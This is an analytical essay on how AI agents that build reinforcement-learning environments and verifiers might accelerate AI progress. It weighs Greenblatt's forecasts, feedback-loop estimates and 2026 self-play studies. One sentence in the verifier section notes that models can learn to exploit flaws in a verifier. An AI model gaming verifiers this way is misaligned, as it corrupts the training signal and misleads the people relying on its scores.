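Agents may not be able to do all the work of building a task. Suppose $600 of the $1,000 pays for coding and $400 pays for an expert to decide what counts as good work. If coding became free, the same budget would pay for 2.2 times as many tasks in the $100 case, instead of 11 times as many, and 1.2 times as many in the $2,400 case.

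If the laboratory can't hire more experts, coding agents could be worth more than these costs suggest. Suppose experts are the only limit, and they spend 60% of their time coding. Agents that took over the coding would let the same experts make 2.5 times as many tasks, provided the laboratory had spare compute to train on them. But if the experts already leave all the coding to engineers, faster coding wouldn't produce more tasks.

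Better tasks could also get around the compute limit in the table, which applies to the number of tasks rather than to how much a model can learn. If more careful work doubled what a model learned from each task, 1.4 times as many tasks would teach it up to 2.8 times as much. Greenblatt suggests that most improvement in environments might come from learning how to make them well, which would raise the value of both the money and the training compute. He thinks this knowledge will carry over to much later models less well than other advances in methods will. But the gain depends on the quality of the checking, where the evidence for a labor speedup is weakest.

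### Better environments and the existing trend

In a September 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt responded to people who thought RL had so far relied on poor environments and that good ones would soon produce a jump in capabilities. He expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the following year or two, but not to push it above the existing trend. His objection doesn't depend on the cost of compute.

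He thinks a steady trend needs a constant supply of new advances, and that laboratories find them because they put in exponentially more effort over time. Without promising improvements ahead, he would expect progress to slow. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably made progress somewhat faster than the trend in 2025, but by less than those two advances did.

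A simple model shows how a real speedup can fade as progress returns to its trend. Greenblatt's formula gives the immediate change and leaves out diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues assume for their calibration that research effort and training efficiency both triple each year. In the simplest formula that fits this assumption, each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next 1% improvement.

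Suppose a one-time fourfold speedup in labor makes algorithmic progress 2.08 times as fast, and research effort otherwise keeps tripling each year. After one year, progress would be 1.21 times as fast as on the old trend, and after two years 1.06 times. The laboratory would end up about eight months ahead of the old trend but progressing at nearly the old speed. To stay at 2.08 times the old speed, it would have to increase its research effort almost tenfold every year instead of threefold.

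### Greenblatt's replies to counterarguments

One counterargument is that laboratories had only recently started to improve their environments, so the trend didn't yet include the benefits. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort came from other work that was probably almost as useful. Laboratories have always moved people to whatever looks most promising, and the trend already includes the gains from this. The situation would be different if environments were a much better investment than anything else, but he saw little public evidence that they were.

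Greenblatt sees no particular reason to expect that agents will soon cross a threshold and build good environments by themselves, because their help with mediocre environments should come first and grow gradually.

He also considers whether laboratories will speed up once they stop making serious mistakes in their training runs. He thinks each jump in scale brings new mistakes. Even a fix equivalent to quadrupling training compute would bring only about half a year of progress, and a laboratory could avoid most of the trouble by training at a quarter of the scale.

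The last counterargument is that OpenAI may have made a breakthrough in scoring answers that are hard to check, which some people inferred from its gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt guessed that the breakthrough was real but would add less than three months of progress on coding agents, because better checking of written proofs may not help much with software. Google DeepMind did about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same method.

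The reply about moving effort is the weakest. One commenter on the post doubted that all possible gains are already part of the trend when labs are short of people and ways to test ideas. Such a lab may leave valuable work undone, which coding agents could do. Another commenter noted that Anthropic took a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots and that Google hadn't managed it after more than two years. He therefore expected labs to do this kind of RL well only in 2026 or 2027.

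Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's index of the best public models kept rising at about the same pace through September 2026, as Greenblatt would expect. But METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with a steady trend unless the acceleration is temporary.

### When agents could build environments mostly alone

Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments. An agent would need to succeed on at least 80% of tasks that take a person 24 hours to do this mostly alone, with people only making suggestions. He expected agents to reach that level in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028.

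Agents have since improved faster than he expected. In the same post, he noted that if the existing trend held, agents would complete half of month-long, easily checked tasks in three years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that they had reached that level by March 2026, at least on coding tasks that need no new ideas. He estimated that the tasks they could complete half the time were between one month and several years long.

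His 80% threshold is harder to judge. He predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would manage only hours or days of work on the same kind of task at 90% reliability. That range includes 24 hours, so agents might reach his threshold on easily checked coding well before 2028.

Greenblatt isn't sure that building environments counts as easily checked coding, because it isn't very easy to tell whether an environment is sound. It is also unclear how much harm results if a large share of environments are quite flawed. He found that agents' judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. If agents became extremely good only at easily checked coding, he would expect a moderate speedup before laboratories ran into some other limit.

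In projects from 2026, agents do much of the environment building within procedures that people designed. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 synthetic applications backed by databases. Agents trained only in these applications also improved on three outside benchmarks. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that generating a task and its environment in one pass makes it hard to ensure that the task is difficult and the verifier is reliable. Its system first creates a blueprint of the valid solutions and the checks, then builds the environment around it. *EnvHarness* (2026) criticizes generation systems for being tied to single domains. It adapts existing environments instead, which raised scores on new tasks by up to nine points.

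Agents are getting better at writing verifiers too. *Veritas* (2026) introduces a system that guides a coding agent through writing them. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the system's verifiers scored 0.79 for agreement with the official verdicts, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A verifier with high agreement could still have a flaw that a model can learn to exploit.

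Greenblatt's date therefore looks late for environments built around easily checked code. But these projects don't show that agents are ahead of his schedule on new kinds of hard task, where someone has to decide what is worth training and whether the score is meaningful.

### Agents that train better agents

The case for a larger effect is that the gains from faster environment building will compound. Better agents build better environments, laboratories train still better agents in them, and those agents build the next set.

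Researchers have built small versions of this loop. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes agents that create bugs in real software and learn to fix them, without bug reports or tests written by people. In *SWE-growth* (2026), Liang, Huang and colleagues started with 101 software problems and let the system adapt its new tasks to what the model could learn. After two rounds, a model with 30 billion weights solved 31.7% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%, and its score on a test of command-line tasks increased to 17.2%, up from 11.0%.

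A stronger model helped by solving tasks that the student couldn't. When the student learned only from its own attempts, its final scores on the two tests were 2.6 and 4.1 points lower, so about two thirds of each gain depended on the stronger model. A laboratory that already has the best model has no stronger one to learn from. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the gains continue.

### How strong the loop is

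Better models make research more productive, more productive research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Their threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index, comes from two rough estimates: that training efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, and that one more point takes roughly 15% more efficiency.

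To estimate the actual effect, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when studies hadn't shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They spread the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff had reported for Claude Mythos Preview over those 16 points, which gives about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The researchers consider 4x very likely too high. With Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x, the same calculation gives less than 3% per point.

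A loop below the threshold can still add to progress. If its strength is 9/15, or 0.6, an initial gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 60% as large as the first, then a third 36% as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. With Greenblatt's guess, the total is only about 1.2 times. Faster environment building would bring some extra progress through the loop, but the amount depends on the same disputed labor speedup as the first calculation.

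The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Post-training data could be one of the stronger parts of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining text may help only once, while laboratories may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data and automate some of the work. They add that AI systems could help design future environments. But they expect faster gains where answers are easy to check, and those gains may not carry over to other work. Some improvements also have low limits. If code already uses half of a chip's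 capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed.

The time each turn of the loop takes also limits the pace of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time per turn rapidly approaches zero. Suppose a laboratory spends two months building environments and four months training, testing and deploying the next model. Building the environments instantly would shorten each turn from six months to four, so the laboratory could complete three turns a year instead of two. Any further gain in speed would have to come from shortening training, testing or deployment.
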